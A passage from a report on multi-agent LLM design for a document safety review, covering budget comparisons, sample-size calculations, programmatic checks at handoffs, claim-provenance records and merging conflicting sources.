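| Divide everything | 9.9 | 12 | 9.1% |
| Divide the reading, and let the orchestrator open the documents | 9.9 | 8 | 7.5% |

The third plan looks best, assuming an orchestrator that can look up the original passages draws conclusions as well as the single agent does. The designer has to test that assumption, because an orchestrator that rarely opens the documents will do no better than under the second plan.

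### Compare the two systems at an equal budget

The next step is to test the chosen plan against the single agent. The budget for this test can follow *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), which limits only the tokens that a system writes, including hidden reasoning, instructions to tools and messages between agents. In the paper's pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so an equal limit on total tokens would mostly have penalised the team for reading the same instructions several times. Reading still costs money, so the designer of a 40-document review should also report the full price of each system.

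How a team compares with a single agent also depends on the baseline. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi pooled several hundred accuracy comparisons and found that teams were on average 3.2 points behind a single run, 5.1 points behind a single model that could answer several times, and 1.2 points behind when the experimenters controlled thinking tokens or iterations. For the safety review, the most informative extra baseline is one agent that saves its findings and clears its context after every ten documents. If it does as well as the four workers, the designer doesn't need an orchestrator.

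### How many claims the comparison needs

If the true shares of false claims are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent claims to check in each system is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and a 5% chance of showing one when none exists (its significance level). Detecting a rise from 10% to 13% takes about 1,770 claims per system, and detecting the fall from 10% to 7.5% expected from the third plan takes about 2,000.

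One review has only 240 claims. Even if those claims were independent, comparing one review from each system could reliably detect a rise from 10% only if the rate reached about 19%.

Claims in the same report are not independent. An agent that misreads the units in a table will get every claim based on that table wrong. If ρ is the correlation between errors in the same report, and the designer checks *m* claims per report, the required number of claims grows by a factor of

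1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

The table applies this to the rise from 10% to 13%.

| Correlation between errors | Claims checked per report | Claims needed per system | Reports needed per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 1,770 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 40 | 3,150 | 79 |
| 0.02 | 240 | 10,230 | 43 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 5,220 | 131 |
| 0.05 | 240 | 22,920 | 96 |

If checking is slow, it is better to check a few claims from each of many reports. At three minutes a claim, the second row still requires more than 300 hours of checking for the two systems, so most designers will need an automatic checker that they have tested against human labels. Giving both systems the same requests also helps, because a topic that is hard for both then affects the comparison less.

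A team that produces one safety review a year can't run a comparison of this size, but it can still run the pilot and the restart test to look for larger differences at particular steps. If those show no clear benefit from division, a single agent is the sensible choice because it is simpler.

### Let a program carry the facts

Some safeguards have much better evidence than others. The cleanest test of a single handoff is in Cheng, Han and Sun's *Think Fast, Talk Smart* (2026). Their system writes short comments on people's sleep. Ordinary code compares the night's measurements with earlier ones, picks the most important change, and decides which explanations the person's records support. It then passes these facts to a language model, which writes the comment.

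Cheng and colleagues replaced one step at a time with a language model and tested six models on 280 nights of data. When a model wrote only the handoff, from facts that were already correct, the share of wrong or unsupported numbers rose from 0.7% to 4.8%. The share of comments with an unsupported explanation rose from about 0.5% to 10.7%, and the cost roughly doubled.

Sleep trackers produce structured records, but with 40 documents a model has to extract the facts first. Each worker could enter them in a table with the number of patients, the condition, the page and the exact sentence from the document, and a program could then copy the rows into the orchestrator's brief. This is similar to giving the writer raw snippets, but more reliable because no model rewrites the table along the way.

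### Check early

Direct evidence also supports checking at each handoff. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, 68.6% of reports contained none of the planted errors when a program checked every handoff, compared with 20.0% when it checked only at the end. The checks required no model calls and added about 0.9 seconds in total. Only one of the 266 corrections rejected a correct number.

The reports did score lower for quality, 3.93 out of 5 against 4.44. But the score measured whether a report was consistent with itself, so a coherent report based on a false number could score higher than an accurate report with a gap in it.

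This method is hard to copy mainly because the program had reference values to compare with, and a designer usually has none. The nearest substitute is to check that each number in a worker's table appears on the cited page. That would catch an invented number but not a real one attached to the wrong group of patients. The planted errors were also large, which made them easy for the program to detect.

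A second agent can check what a program can't, but it needs clear instructions. Anthropic warns that a checker told only to judge whether the output is good will approve almost anything.

### Keep a record of where each claim came from

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested something close to the separate status field that Hu recommended. They took claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts and passed each one through five agents. Each agent had to write "a concise verified summary" for the next without receiving any new evidence. In one version the agents passed on plain text, and in the other each claim came with a record of its status, source, evidence and history.

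| Share after five agents | Plain text | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported added detail, same model throughout | 31.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsupported added detail, five different models | 59.0% | 2.9% |
| Claims with unchanged meaning, same model throughout | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Claims with unchanged meaning, five different models | 31.3% | 95.7% |

These effects are large, but the agents may have achieved them by copying. With five different models, the first three agents added nothing and the measured change in meaning was zero, as it would be if they had repeated the claim almost word for word. An agent that has to condense ten documents into a page can't copy them that closely. The word "verified" in the instructions may also have encouraged the agents without records to embellish. The models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and Cao and Dou don't report what resources the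 records required or which part of them helped.

A record also helps only if its contents are correct. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, studied private facts that came with limits on who could see them. When summaries had to fit into 25 words, they nearly always kept the facts but often dropped the limits. With a separate field correctly listing the permitted audience, there were no leaks in 48 tests. When the researchers put wrong audiences in the list, facts leaked in 44 of 48 tests, as many as with no limits at all.

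That study measured privacy, but the lesson probably applies to a field that marks a claim as verified. The worker that wrote the claim shouldn't fill in that field. In the safety review, the program that looks for the number on the cited page could fill it in, and it should write only what it has checked, such as "number found on page 6".

### Structured handoffs between roles

The evidence for structured handoffs in general is weaker than it looks. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested chains of three agents on multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor answered after seeing the proposal, and a critic made the final choice. All three saw the whole question, so this was a replicated system.

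In the simple chains, each agent received only the previous answer. In the structured ones, the system also validated each output and passed it on in a fixed format. The structured chains scored higher in 17 of 24 comparisons, the same in two and lower in five. The largest gain was 36.2 points and the largest loss was 2.3. The structured chains cost two to three times as much as a single model and took up to 25 seconds to answer, compared with about two seconds in the lightest setups.

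However, much of the largest gains seems unrelated to handoffs. Claude answered 53.5% of the programming questions correctly alone. As the planner in a structured chain, it got 96.1% right before any other agent had contributed. GPT-4o's score rose from 69.3% to 89.0% in the same way. A handoff can't improve an answer that comes before it, so the likelier cause is a difference in the prompts or in how the system read the answers. The two later agents helped a little. In the chains that Claude started, they reduced wrong answers from 15 to 9 out of 381.

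### Merge the sources' claims before writing

When documents disagree, an orchestrator may smooth over the conflict as it writes. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, moved that decision into a separate step. They worked with film reviews. A large model first recorded each critic's opinion of the plot, script, performances and so on. A program then looked for the overall verdict ω that disagreed least with the critics' opinions *K*₁ to *K*ₙ:

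*D*(ω) = *f*(*d*(ω, *K*₁), …, *d*(ω, *K*ₙ))

Here *d* measures how far the verdict is from one critic's opinions, and *f* combines the distances. Another model then turned the merged verdict into prose.

The table compares this with having one model read all the reviews and combine them as it writes. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10.

| Model that wrote the summary | Shows disagreement: combined while writing | Shows disagreement: merged first | Supported by reviews: combined while writing | Supported by reviews: merged first |
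|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 | 2.16 | 7.94 |
| Llama 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 | 4.96 | 8.31 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 | 8.19 | 8.17 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 | 8.73 | 8.20 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 | 8.11 | 8.52 |

Merging first helped the two Llama models a lot, made little difference to the Qwen models, and made GPT-5 worse at showing disagreement. The comparison also gives merging an advantage, because a model with 72 billion parameters had read the reviews on behalf of the smaller ones.

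The method is particularly dangerous in a safety review. Suppose that nine documents report no liver damage and one reports damage. If *f* adds up the distances, the merged verdict is "no damage", as in a majority vote. If *f* takes the largest distance, the two verdicts tie, and averaging them makes the evidence look evenly split. The client needs to know that one trial out of ten found damage and that its patients were also taking a statin, and both merged results leave this out. A designer can keep the separate step but skip the merging by having a program list what each document found and give the orchestrator the whole list.
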